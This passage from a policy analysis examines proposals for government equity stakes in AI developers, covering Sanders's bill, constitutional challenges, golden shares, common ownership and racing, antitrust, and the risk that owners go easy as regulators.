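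The commission might be able to work around the ban. It could publish one safety policy and apply it to each company separately, as Norway's fund does with its voting guidelines. Or it could leave the decision to its board representatives, since directors cast their own votes and the ban covers only the commission. But both methods would invite lawsuits from companies that wanted to release sooner. An explicit exception for safety standards would carry much less legal risk.

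### What the public would find out

At least once a quarter, the commission would publish how it voted its shares at each company. It would not have to give reasons or announce its votes in advance. These records would mostly cover votes on directors, pay and mergers, because shareholders rarely vote on safety and the important safety votes would take place on the boards.

The bill is also meant to disclose the positions that the fund's representatives take on company boards, but a drafting error prevents this. The commission must publish an annual report on the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company, but commissioners are barred from serving on these boards. If the clause is read literally, the report would be empty and the fund's representatives would not have to disclose anything. The clause may be left over from an earlier draft in which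 commissioners sat on the boards themselves. Replacing "commissioner" with "representative" would fix the error, although the report would still leave out confidential information that could move the share price.

### Is a tax paid in shares a taking of property?

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without just compensation, and the bill offers none. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), which a law professor wrote before the bill's text came out, argues that calling the measure a tax makes no difference, because otherwise the government could take over a house and call it a tax payable in land-use rights. The article relies on *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), in which the Supreme Court ruled that New York had taken a landlord's property by making her give up a small part of her roof for cable television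 equipment.

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) is a closer match than *Loretto*, which concerned the physical occupation of a building. In *Horne*, the government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop to support the price, and the Court ruled that the government had to pay for the raisins. But the government did not defend that programme as a tax, and the Court has repeatedly held that taxes are not takings.

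The dispute therefore depends on whether handing over half of a company can count as a tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a 1929 decision in which the Supreme Court let Maryland tax oyster packers by taking a tenth of their empty shells, which the state used to restore the oyster beds. The decision shows that a government can collect a tax in something other than money, but it gives much less support to a tax that takes half. Maryland's tax also didn't give the state a vote on how to run the packing houses.

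Control may be the bill's biggest legal weakness. Sanders has said he wants the shares for their votes as well as their value, and Reason points out that control over the use of property is a key part of owning it. Taking non-voting shares would look more like an ordinary tax, but it would defeat half of his purpose. The bill's finding that AI is a "public resource" probably doesn't strengthen its legal case much. In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy cites Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who observes that the Norwegian and Alaskan funds grew from resources that those governments already owned or controlled.

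The government's one good reply would be that it is not taking anyone's existing shares, and that a company that issues new ones keeps all its offices, chips and cash. In the AIG case, an appeals court held that the claim over a forced issue of shares belonged to the company, not its shareholders. OpenAI or Nvidia would certainly sue, but might struggle to prove how much the company itself had lost. If a court did order full compensation for the shareholders' losses, the federal government could not afford to pay the $7 trillion, which is roughly what it spends in a year.

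The companies could also argue that this is a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population unless it is an income tax. Mississippi has less than 1% of the population and few AI companies, but its share of a $7 trillion tax would be about $60 billion, so dividing the tax this way could not work in practice. The bill tries to avoid the rule by calling the tax an excise, which is a tax on an activity. In 1911 the Court upheld a federal excise on doing business as a corporation, but the amount of that tax depended on the company's income. This tax takes half the shares whether a company earns $201 million from AI or $50 billion, so it looks more like a tax on ownership. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court avoided deciding whether Congress may tax wealth without dividing the tax among the states.

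In *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), Bearer-Friend and Polcz expected lawsuits on both grounds. No precedent covers a tax paid in voting shares, but the current Court would probably be more receptive to the companies, particularly on the taking of control.

### Could the president dismiss the commissioners?

The bill lets the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The law that created the FTC used the same words, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* explains. Trump dismissed an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, without accusing her of any of these, and she sued.

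On 29 June 2026, 11 days after Sanders introduced his bill, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the justices voted six to three to strike down the FTC commissioners' protection from removal and overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed it. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials who exercise the president's power must be removable by the president.

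The ruling left some exceptions. Officials whose work has traditionally been outside the executive branch may keep their protection, HR Dive reported, and Roberts gave the Federal Reserve as an example. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to keep Lisa Cook as a Federal Reserve governor while her lawsuit continued, according to Ballotpedia. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, called that decision narrow.

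Supporters of the bill could argue that the commissioners would only manage investments, which is not executive power. That argument would be hard to win because the commission would be part of the Treasury and would vote federally owned shares to pursue public policy. When the Court protected the Federal Reserve, it relied on the long tradition of independent monetary policy, which a new commission would lack.

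A court would probably strike down the limit on removal and leave the rest of the law in force. A president could then dismiss any commissioner who refused to vote against a chief executive he disliked. He could dismiss four of the seven commissioners and leave their seats empty. Because the bill sets no quorum, the other three might claim the right to vote half the shares in every large AI company. Sanders designed the commission to keep this power away from any one person, but without the limit on removal, the bill could give it to the president.

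The lists of nominees may also be open to legal challenge. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* quotes Roberts as writing that Congress may not "saddle" the president with people "with whom he cannot work". A president could argue that a list with only one name does that.

Sanders could try to put the commission under Congress instead. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. But in 1986 the Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, and running a $7 trillion fund would probably count as doing so.

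### A golden share instead of half the company

The idea of collecting tax in shares predates the bill. The economist Dean Baker suggested replacing the corporate income tax with government shareholdings, so that a 21% tax on profits would become a 21% stake. Bearer-Friend and Polcz applied the idea to AI in 2025. They also pointed to a settlement that year in which Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, gave the people whose data it had used a 23% stake as compensation.

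Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, supports this approach in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* but wants stronger powers over the companies. He doubts that the shares would raise much money. AI companies rarely pay dividends, so the government would have to keep selling shares until it had none left. It could take new shares every year instead, but that might eventually wipe out the private shareholders.

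He also sees a political risk that voters may blame a government that owned half of a company and failed to prevent a disaster, even though shareholders are not normally liable for harm their company causes. This risk seems greater under Sanders's bill than under a passive stake, because the fund's own representatives might have approved the model that caused the harm.

Avi-Yonah values the tax mainly as a chance to regulate the companies, so he wants the government to have a golden share in each leading AI developer. He objects that Bearer-Friend and Polcz offer only limited governance rights. Sanders's bill goes further than their original proposal because the fund could use half the votes to elect a whole board. A golden share could still be more useful for safety if it covered the release of models, since the government could veto a release without winning a board election, persuading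 a board or owning $7 trillion of shares. But a company forced to issue a golden share for nothing could still sue over the loss of control, and a president who could dismiss the share's guardians would also control the veto.

Avi-Yonah does not specify which decisions his golden share would cover. He also suggests that AI may need the kind of public utility regulation that American governments developed for railways, electricity and water. Officials supervised those companies and set their prices without needing to own shares in them.

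## Why do some argue that a public stake must carry governance conditions?

People who want a governing stake argue that a dividend pays the public after the company has made its money but does nothing to prevent harm. Suppose a new model earns its developer $2 billion and causes $3 billion of damage to other people. A government with a non-voting 5% stake and no right to object to the release would receive at most $100 million, while its citizens bore the damage.

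In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues for taking shares partly because AI companies trained their models on the books, songs, code and conversations of millions of people, mostly without permission or payment. He thinks this gives the public a claim on the proceeds. He also wants the government to be able to "block decisions that hurt our citizens", and he fears that AI smarter than humans could act on its own with catastrophic results.

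Not all of these reasons require voting rights. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026), an article in a socialist magazine, separates Bernie Sanders's case for the fund into compensation, steering and revenue. Only steering needs governance rights. A licence fee or non-voting shares could compensate people for their work.

Supporters also worry that a government with shares but no votes would profit from harm the company causes. American states have been in a similar position with tobacco. In 1998 the largest cigarette companies agreed to pay the states every year for the cost of treating smokers. In 2003 an Illinois judge required Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, and the company warned that it might miss its next payment. The attorneys general of more than 30 states then asked for a smaller bond. The states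 owned no shares in Philip Morris, but their budgets depended on its income, much as a public dividend would depend on OpenAI's. The example also weakens the case for a governing stake, because a government with votes would be just as tempted to protect the company's income.

The LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, makes a similar complaint about Intel. It argues that the company got capital with no conditions attached, while taxpayers took on risk but gained no control, and the returns went to private investors. The argument is right about control but looks wrong about returns, since by late 2026 the government's shares were worth about three times what it had paid.

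### Why not rely on rules?

One Project, an organisation co-founded by Justin Rosenstein, a co-founder of the software company Asana, wants the public to hold "a governing share" in every AI company above a certain size, through institutions that no administration controls. Its paper *How to Make AI Serve the Public* tries to explain why it is not enough for a government to block harmful products by law, which it can do without owning any of the company.

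One Project argues that rules can only constrain a company from outside, while an owner can change the company's purpose. Its main evidence is American radio. In the 1920s, Congress declared the airwaves public and gave broadcasters duties to serve the public interest. According to One Project, industry lobbying removed every meaningful duty over the following decades.

The history of radio shows that rules can weaken over time, but not that public shareholdings last longer. A lobbyist who can persuade Congress to drop a licence condition can also persuade it to sell a stake or give up the voting rights attached to it. One Project replies that people fight to keep institutions that benefit them, citing the Alaska Permanent Fund. But Alaskans are defending an annual payment, and nobody has tested whether voters would defend a government seat on a company's board.

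One Project also bases its most important safety claim on rules, calling a single process that sets rules for all AI companies "the only exit from the race to the bottom". Ownership is one of four parts of its plan, alongside rules, incentives and shared wealth. It expects that the public's best chance of getting shares will come in a crisis, when an AI company needs a bailout and the government can set terms.

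The research institute Data & Society (2026) objects to the Trump administration's goals in using federal power, including its equity stakes, but does not want the government to retreat.

### What Anthropic proposed

Sanders writes that Anthropic "similarly proposed" national wealth funds with stakes in AI. The idea appears in Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), which lists nine groups of policy ideas the company collected from economists and other experts. The fund is among the ideas for a future with dramatic job losses and worsening inequality. The post suggests that government investment could then "shape the sector's behavior" as well as spread the wealth.

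Those words come closer to Sanders's position than anything in OpenAI's policy paper. But the post does not mention votes or board seats, or say which behaviour the government would change. It also says that the ideas are not necessarily Anthropic's positions.

Anthropic's later framework supports shared ownership but would rely on regulation for control. Even if unemployment stays near 5%, Anthropic (2026) wants every American to have a capital account, which AI companies' shares could help fund. It lists AI wealth funds only for unemployment above historical peaks, among policies it is "not yet ready to advocate". If unemployment reached about 10%, it would support government regulations and incentives to manage the pace at which AI replaces workers. These would have to apply to every firm, because a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market". Sanders can therefore cite Anthropic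 as open to public ownership, but the company has not endorsed voting rights for the public's shares.

### Conditions on public money

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, supports both public stakes in companies and public conditions on them. She argues that the state should own shares because its investments helped to build Silicon Valley. She thinks the government was right to want shares in Intel, but in an interview with Marketplace (2025) she objected that Trump was removing the safeguards in the CHIPS Act, which pushed companies to improve working conditions and limit purchases of their own shares.

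Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023), in *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, treat contracts as a key place to set such conditions. A contract can, for example, require a company to share knowledge or make its products accessible. A government that gave an AI developer cheap computing power could, without owning any shares, require outside tests of each model and cut off access if the company refused.

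The evidence that conditions work is limited. Reid, in a Harvard series on Mazzucato and Rodrik's paper, cites South Korea in the 1970s as a success, but reports that governments elsewhere sometimes created inefficient national champions. NEIS Center's *Industrial Policy Conditionality* warns that the good examples come from East Asia in the 1980s and 1990s, when companies were catching up with technology that already existed. Bulfone, Ergen and Maggor (2024), in *The political economy of conditionality and the new industrial policy*, add that whether governments impose conditions depends more on politics than on technical design.

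Conditions also work better when an inspector can measure compliance. Pamilih cites the CHIPS Act's limit on expanding chip production in "countries of concern", which officials can check by counting factories. Checking whether a model is safe would be much harder.

A government also needs something to offer in return for governance conditions. Under the 5% proposal, OpenAI would give it shares for free, so the government would have no payment to withhold if the company broke a condition. It would have to bargain with its other powers, such as contracts and export controls, and the Intel case shows how easily that can turn into a threat.

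### Giving the vote to someone other than a minister

Critics often object that a governing stake would give control of AI companies to whoever won the last election. Several proposals address this by giving that control to someone else.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) suggests a golden share held by a perpetual purpose trust, which is a trust that serves a stated purpose instead of named people. A committee would run the trust, made up of either a representative sample of the public chosen by lot or people elected by stakeholders. This golden share would be stronger than the one in U.S. Steel because it could outvote all the other shares. The idea takes up one sentence in a long paper about publishing model weights, so most details are missing, including how long members would serve and what information they would get.

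If OpenAI had given such a trust a say over restarts, the committee would have heard from the company and outside evaluators in September 2026 and then voted on whether training could resume. Members chosen by lot have no donors and do not run for election. If the company had set up the trust voluntarily, a president probably could not dismiss them, because they would not be federal officials. If Congress created the trust and gave it public powers, the president could claim the same power to dismiss them that he would have over Sanders's commissioners.

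One Project argues that ordinary people could judge such a question because they would set goals and limits and leave the technical work to experts. It cites citizens' assemblies in Ireland, which helped break political deadlocks over same-sex marriage and abortion. It also wrongly describes the recommendations of France's climate convention as binding. President Macron rejected three of the convention's 149 proposals outright, and the government and parliament weakened many others.

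The Irish assemblies had months to consider questions of values. A committee deciding on a restart would have to judge, perhaps within days, whether engineers had fixed a particular flaw. People chosen by lot seem better suited to writing a mandate than to using a veto under time pressure.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* addresses companies rather than governments. It suggests that an outside organisation could hold a golden share as an "emergency brake" against specific violations of a company's mission. It also suggests that a council of experts and members of the public could have a seat on the board, and that juries could score the severity of harmful test results. Employees could get extra votes, as they did at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. *Shared Code* concedes that employees may not act in the public interest when they stand to make a lot of money,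 and OpenAI's experience in 2023 gives some support to that concern.

Both organisations point to Germany, where large companies must give workers seats on their supervisory boards. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) studied a 1994 reform that exempted new stock corporations from giving workers a third of the seats. Companies that kept the worker directors invested more than the exempt ones but did not pay higher wages. These findings ease the concern that outside directors ruin companies, but they also weaken the case that a minority of directors can change much.

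Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, relies on ordinary company law. He wants investors all over the world, including foreign governments, to buy shares in the companies developing AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). The host government would regulate the companies and could still block a dangerous product, but it would promise not to nationalise them. Bostrom expects powerful people with money in a company to defend its property rights, and he trusts those rights more than a new institution.

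Bostrom also argues that wide shareholding is fairer than nationalisation. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. An AI project owned equally by all Americans would score about 0.96, because 95.8% of the world's people would own nothing. He estimates that global share ownership is more equal, at 0.90 to 0.92.

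But that estimate is of shares, not votes. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each and some founders' shares carry 1,000. If a company had 1,000 shares and founders held ten of the 1,000-vote shares, with the rest ordinary, the founders would have 91% of the votes. A foreign government with 200 ordinary shares, or 20% of the company, would have less than 2% of the votes. Bostrom says that the numbers are only illustrative, that votes should ideally be spread widely, and that he does not put the model forward with a very high level of conviction.

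### Could one owner of several developers slow the race?

The strongest safety argument for a public stake is that an owner of several competing developers loses less when one of them slows down. Suppose company A is considering a six-week safety test. The delay would cost it $1 billion in profit, $800 million of which would go to company B as customers switched. The test would also save A $300 million in expected legal costs.

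An investor with 5% of A alone would lose $35 million if A ran the test. An investor with 5% of both companies would lose $35 million on A but gain $40 million on B, a net gain of $5 million. The common owner should therefore support the test.

A's managers may not do what the common owner wants. Economists often assume that managers maximise their own company's profit plus a fraction λ of the rival's profit, where λ depends on who owns the two companies:

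λ = Σ(*v* × *b*) / Σ(*v* × *a*)

For each of A's shareholders, *v* is their fraction of A's votes, *a* is their fraction of A's shares and *b* is their fraction of B's shares. The sums run over all of A's shareholders. In this example the managers would run the test only if λ were above 0.875, because 87.5% of B's $800 million gain equals A's net loss of $700 million.

| Who owns A (one share, one vote) | Who owns B | λ | Would A run the test? |
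|---|---|---|---|
| Government 5%, tiny investors 95% | Government 5%, others | Almost 1 | Yes |
| Government 5%, founder 50%, tiny investors 45% | Government 5%, others | 0.01 | No |
| Government 50%, founder 50% | Government 50%, others | 0.5 | No |

The first row shows a weakness in the theory. The theory implies that managers would treat a 5% shareholder's wishes as decisive if every other shareholder were tiny, even though that shareholder could not elect a director on its own. The second row is closer to Meta or Alphabet, where founders control the votes.

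*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gives some theoretical support for the safety argument. It models teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Teams take fewer risks when they mind less if another team wins, and an owner with shares in every team would mind less. But the danger can increase when teams know more about each other's progress, so a public owner that collected information and passed it between developers could make the race worse.

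A company outside the fund could also undermine the arrangement. If company C took $600 million of the $800 million that A lost, B would gain only $200 million, and the common owner would lose $25 million by supporting the test. The fund would therefore need shares in nearly every serious competitor, including those abroad. Bostrom hopes foreign investment in American developers might make other countries feel less urgency to compete, but he accepts that it would not currently make rivals abandon their own projects.

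AI developers already share some owners. Google owns a large stake in Anthropic while competing with it, and the same index fund managers hold shares in Alphabet and Meta. Shared ownership has not visibly slowed the race, but this is weak evidence of whether it could, since these investors have not asked for a slowdown and could not outvote the founders.

### Evidence from airlines and other industries

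Most research on common ownership is about whether it raises prices. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), Azar, Schmalz and Tecu studied American airlines, whose largest shareholders included the same few fund managers. They compared changes in ownership with changes in fares on the same routes from 2001 to 2014, and estimated that common ownership raised fares by 3% to 7%. They found a similar pattern using only the ownership changes caused by BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival fund manager, a deal that had little to do with airline fares.

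Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) disputed this in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. The original measure combined who owned the airlines with how many passengers each airline carried on a route. When they separated the two, the link with fares came from passenger numbers, not ownership. Passenger numbers and fares affect each other, so this link does not show that owners affected fares. The result also depended on the original study's treatment of bankrupt airlines, whose shareholders have little control.

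Evidence from other industries is mixed. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) tested the theory on American breakfast cereals and found that prices fitted better with each company maximising its own profit. *Common Ownership and Market Entry* (Newham, Seldeslachts and Banal-Estañol, 2018) found that a maker of generic medicines was less likely to enter a market when it had more owners in common with the maker of the branded medicine. A typical increase in common ownership (one standard deviation) reduced the chance of entry by 9% to 13%. This study is closer to the AI case because it concerns whether a company launches a product.

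The most relevant study may be *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (2023), in which Li, Liu and Taylor examined drug start-ups that shared a venture capital investor. These investors often have board seats, so they can influence research directly. They tended to withhold money from the lagging start-up and hold back its projects. A public fund that did the same would leave fewer AI developers competing, but it would not necessarily make the leading developer more careful.

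These studies make it plausible that a common owner with real power can affect research and product launches. They are much weaker evidence that a passive 5% stake in each developer would do so, and none of them measures safety.

### The antitrust problem

The law can treat slowing a race between AI developers as weakening competition. The Clayton Act bars share purchases that may substantially lessen competition, but it exempts investors who buy only for investment and do not use their votes to weaken competition. A government fund with shares in several AI developers would therefore be fairly safe if it stayed passive, but would be exposed to legal challenge if it used its shares to govern them. The Act also generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors, so the fund would need different directors at each company.

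An AI fund could face a lawsuit alleging that it made developers release fewer models. Texas and other states brought a similar suit in November 2024 against BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which own shares in competing coal companies. The states allege that these fund managers raised coal prices by pressing the companies to produce less, partly for the sake of the climate. The fund managers deny it. In August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed.

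A good motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 a professional body for engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court ruled against it because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is dangerous.

The fund might not be liable, because the Supreme Court held in 2004 that antitrust law does not apply to the Postal Service, which is part of the federal government. But companies that agreed to slow down could still be liable, and Sanders's bill forbids its commission from coordinating competitors regardless.

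Congress could exempt safety measures from antitrust law. Bostrom considers a broader waiver that would let one leading AI company buy its competitors. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the benefit of an international project would come from giving it a monopoly on AGI development and limiting the leading country's power. Either approach would reduce racing by removing competitors.

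If Congress were willing to exempt a shared safety test, it could instead require the test by law, which would also cover developers in which the public owned no shares. Supporters of a governing stake could reply that legislation takes too long and cannot anticipate every danger, while an owner with a consent right can respond within days. Bostrom agrees that regulation alone may be too slow, but he proposes closer contact between the company and the government, such as regular meetings with a task force or officials working inside the company, neither of which requires a shareholder vote.

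### What a governing owner would need

The argument assumes that the public's representative would have enforceable rights. The golden share in U.S. Steel is some evidence that a government can hold such rights, but nobody has tested a veto over a model release.

The owner would also need information. The review of OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research shows that outsiders can get it if the company grants them access, and a contract could require the company to grant that access.

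Governments can acquire expertise, too. Since 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading companies' models before release, without owning shares in them. A fund could hire similar experts or pay such an institute for advice, though testing a model is a different job from deciding whether a risk justifies a $1 billion delay.

The least certain assumption is that the owner would be willing to lose money. Norway's fund has sold shares on ethical grounds, but parliament suspended the rules once they threatened its big technology holdings. An American fund that paid every citizen annually would face even more pressure, because voters would see their cheques shrink when a safety delay reduced the fund's income.

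## Why do others want a silent stake, or none?

Critics of a governing stake fear that a government with shares in an AI company would stop writing safety rules that lower the company's value. If a new rule cut OpenAI's value by a tenth from its November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, a government with 5% of the shares would lose $6.25 billion on paper. If it owned half the company, as Bernie Sanders proposes, it would lose $62.5 billion.

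They disagree about what to do instead. Kalash would let the public own a small stake but not vote its shares. The Cato Institute, the R Street Institute, the American Action Forum and David Sacks want no stake at all. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders share the senator's aims but would pursue them through taxes and a publicly run AI model.

### A small stake without votes

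Kalash thinks that AI companies need public trust and that giving the state 1% to 5% of their shares could help them earn it. The government would hold non-voting shares or warrants in developers that benefit from public computing power, defence contracts or energy support. A separate fund would spend the returns on things like retraining workers and giving schools access to AI.

He admits that a company might offer the shares as "political insurance", since giving up a small stake could cost it less than strict regulation or an antitrust case. He therefore wants a hard rule that the stake brings no immunity from antitrust law, no waiver of liability, no preference in government contracts and no protection from safety rules. He also wants the government to promise not to rescue the company automatically if it fails.

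This rule would be hard to enforce. The public can see a waiver that Congress writes into law, but not a regulator's decision not to open an investigation. Congress also cannot stop a later Congress from rescuing a company. Because Kalash leaves safety to general laws, the public would get money from a silent stake but no protection if those laws were weak.

### No stake

Writing for Cato, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) argue in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety* that the government should regulate AI companies and leave investment to the market. They worry that a president could put political pressure on a company and call it protecting the public's investment.

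American Action Forum's *AI*, an analysis from a centre-right think tank, adds that customers might choose AI tools for their political connections instead of their quality. It also argues that putting different government directors on the boards of competing developers probably wouldn't keep the companies independent, because all the directors would represent the same owner.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute would rather have broad taxes or rules that apply to every company. In the institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI*, he calls the 5% proposal "a recipe for cronyism and regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to supervise. As evidence, he cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the Civil Aeronautics Board in the 1970s and concluded that it protected the airlines from competition.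 But the board regulated airlines without owning them, so the example counts against close regulation at least as much as against public ownership.

Sacks fears a "central government AI" that could rewrite history, spy on Americans and tie benefits to approved behaviour, according to Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026). He is describing a government that both owns and controls AI, so his warning applies much more to Sanders's bill than to a non-voting 5% stake in OpenAI.

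### Taxes and a public AI model

In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), Nathan Sanders and Schneier argue that the senator should separate sharing the money from shaping the technology. A fund that owned Nvidia shares would want Nvidia to sell as many chips as possible, as its private investors do. They suspect AI billionaires are open to public ownership because they expect favourable policies worth more than the shares they give up.

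They suggest raising the money through taxes instead. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a tax on the energy that data centres use, and others have proposed one on tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process. Either tax would raise money even from a company that makes no profit. For example, a data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise $87.6 million. Fifty such centres would raise about $4.4 billion a year, or $13 for each American. The government might raise $184 for each American by selling a 5% stake in OpenAI, but it could do so only once.

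To shape the technology, they propose an "AI Public Option", meaning models that public institutions build and run under democratic control. Private companies would have to match or beat these models to win customers. Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities trained on a public supercomputer using appropriately licensed data. They concede that Apertus does not seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance, but rate it far higher on transparency and respect for copyright.

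A public model such as Apertus could put pressure on private companies over price, privacy and copyright. It would do much less to prevent a dangerous release, because customers who want the most capable model would not switch to it. If a public laboratory did catch up, it would become another competitor in the race.

The objection to ownership also applies in part to the taxes. A Treasury that taxes data centres earns more when companies build more of them. But the tax would give it no reason to favour one developer over another, whereas owning shares in only one might.

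### Does a government go easier on companies it owns?

The government already has a financial interest in corporate profits, because a company normally owes 21 cents in federal corporation tax on each extra dollar of taxable profit. A 5% stake would give it a claim on about four of the remaining 79 cents, increasing that interest by about a fifth. A 50% stake would add almost 40 cents, nearly twice as much as the tax.

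Shares can also affect a politician's reputation. Sen's *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?* reports Trump saying that the Intel investment had generated $60 billion to $70 billion. At Intel's late-2026 price of $62.54, the government's shares were worth at most $27 billion, before subtracting what it had paid for them. A president who boasts about a gain like this has a reason to avoid decisions that would shrink it, even though none of the money is his.

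The best-known evidence that governments are lenient with public bodies comes from environmental law. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared publicly and privately owned facilities subject to the same rules. Their records covered more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and more than 4,200 water utilities from 2010 to 2013 (Indiana University, *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, 2015).

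| Measure | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals breaking the Clean Air Act | 9% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals committing high-priority violations | 20% more likely |
| Fines for power plants and hospitals that broke the Act | 20% less likely |
| Any punitive sanction for those violators | 1% less likely |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more |
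| Formal enforcement against water utilities that broke the rules | 3% less likely |

Except for fines, the differences in punishment are mostly smaller than the differences in violations. *Environmental Regulation* (Teodoro and Konisky, 2015) gives several reasons. A city water company needs political support to raise its prices and pay for repairs. A fine falls on the public the regulator is trying to protect, and the regulator cannot realistically close the only water supplier in town.

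Most of these reasons would not apply to OpenAI if the government owned 5% of it. The company would still have private investors, and customers could switch to a competitor. The regulators in the study also usually did not own the facilities, so they were not protecting their own income. The findings are probably more worrying for a publicly run AI model, which would be more like a city water company. Konisky warned against treating the findings as a simple argument for privatisation.

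Telephone companies in the European Union are a closer comparison, because governments often kept part of the former monopoly while new competitors entered the market. The competitors had to pay the former monopoly to connect calls, at rates that regulators set. These rates tended to be higher where the state had a large stake, which suggests that governments used regulation to protect their investments. The effect was weaker where the regulator was more independent.

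General Motors is the closest American case involving safety. The Treasury owned shares in the company from 2009 to 2013, while another federal agency regulated the safety of its cars. Some of GM's ignition switches could slip out of position and disable the airbags, and the company later accepted claims for 124 deaths. The agency considered investigating in 2007 and 2010 but decided against it both times. The government was GM's largest shareholder in 2010 but owned none of it in 2007, so ownership does not seem to explain the failure to investigate.

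Recent American stakes are suggestive evidence at best. In October 2025 the government announced a 10% stake in Trilogy Metals, a mineral exploration company, on the same day that Trump approved a road in Alaska that would give access to the company's deposits. The Biden administration had rejected the road, but Trump's first administration had approved it in 2020, before the government owned any of the company. According to CBS News, Democrats in Congress worry that nothing prevents the stakes from influencing permits.

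Regulators can also have a financial interest when the government owns no shares. In January 2026 the government made its approval of some AI chip sales to China conditional on receiving part of the proceeds, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). An official who refuses such a sale on security grounds therefore costs the Treasury money. Owning part of Nvidia would add to this conflict of interest, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) points out.

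### What Norway's oil shares show

Nathan Sanders and Schneier claim that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy, and that its sovereign wealth fund has not made the companies greener. They give no data, and the record is mixed.

The fund owns small stakes in foreign oil companies. Separately, the Norwegian state owns 67% of Equinor, the country's largest oil producer, and could force it to change course. Instead, the state has repeatedly voted against climate proposals from other shareholders and continues to license new exploration. But Norway has also taxed carbon emissions from its offshore oil industry since 1991, which costs Equinor money.

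Norway's oil policy is hard to blame on share ownership in particular. The state earns far more from oil taxes and its direct interests in oil fields than from Equinor's dividends, so it would still depend on oil if it sold all its Equinor shares. Norway is better evidence that governments protect industries that bring them a lot of money, whether through taxes or shares.

Norway has been stricter about safety. In November 2004 gas leaked from a well below the Snorre A platform, which had more than 200 people on board. The state then owned more than 70% of the platform's operator, Statoil (now Equinor). The safety regulator found serious failures in the company's planning, and the authorities fined it 80 million kroner.

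### Can the government separate the owner from the regulator?

At the time of the Snorre leak, Norway's oil ministry held the Statoil shares, while the safety regulator answered to the labour ministry. Supporters of public ownership can cite this arrangement and the European telephone regulators as evidence that separating ownership from regulation limits the conflict of interest. The separate fund that Kalash proposes would create a similar separation for AI.

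The United States would have to change a lot to copy Norway. The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares, runs export controls and houses the federal centre that tests AI models. Congress could move the shares to another body, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* a president can dismiss the heads of most regulators and probably the managers of a public fund too. That power would make the fund and the regulators less independent of each other.

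Congress would also have a conflict of interest that no such separation can remove, because it writes the safety laws and would spend the fund's income. If a safety law reduced the value of AI companies by a tenth, the $1,030 a year that Sanders's fund might pay for each American would eventually fall by about $103.

Separation seems adequate for a silent 5% stake in every leading developer, because the stake would give the government a smaller financial interest than it already has through tax, and no reason to favour one large developer over another. Separation would probably not be enough for a fund that owned half the industry and paid for cheques that voters had come to expect.

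### How could politicians misuse a stake?

Politicians might use a stake to influence what AI models tell people. R Street argues that this makes an AI company riskier to own than a steel company, because people use the models' answers to form beliefs. But governments can apply the same pressure without shares. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. Thierer points out that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war.

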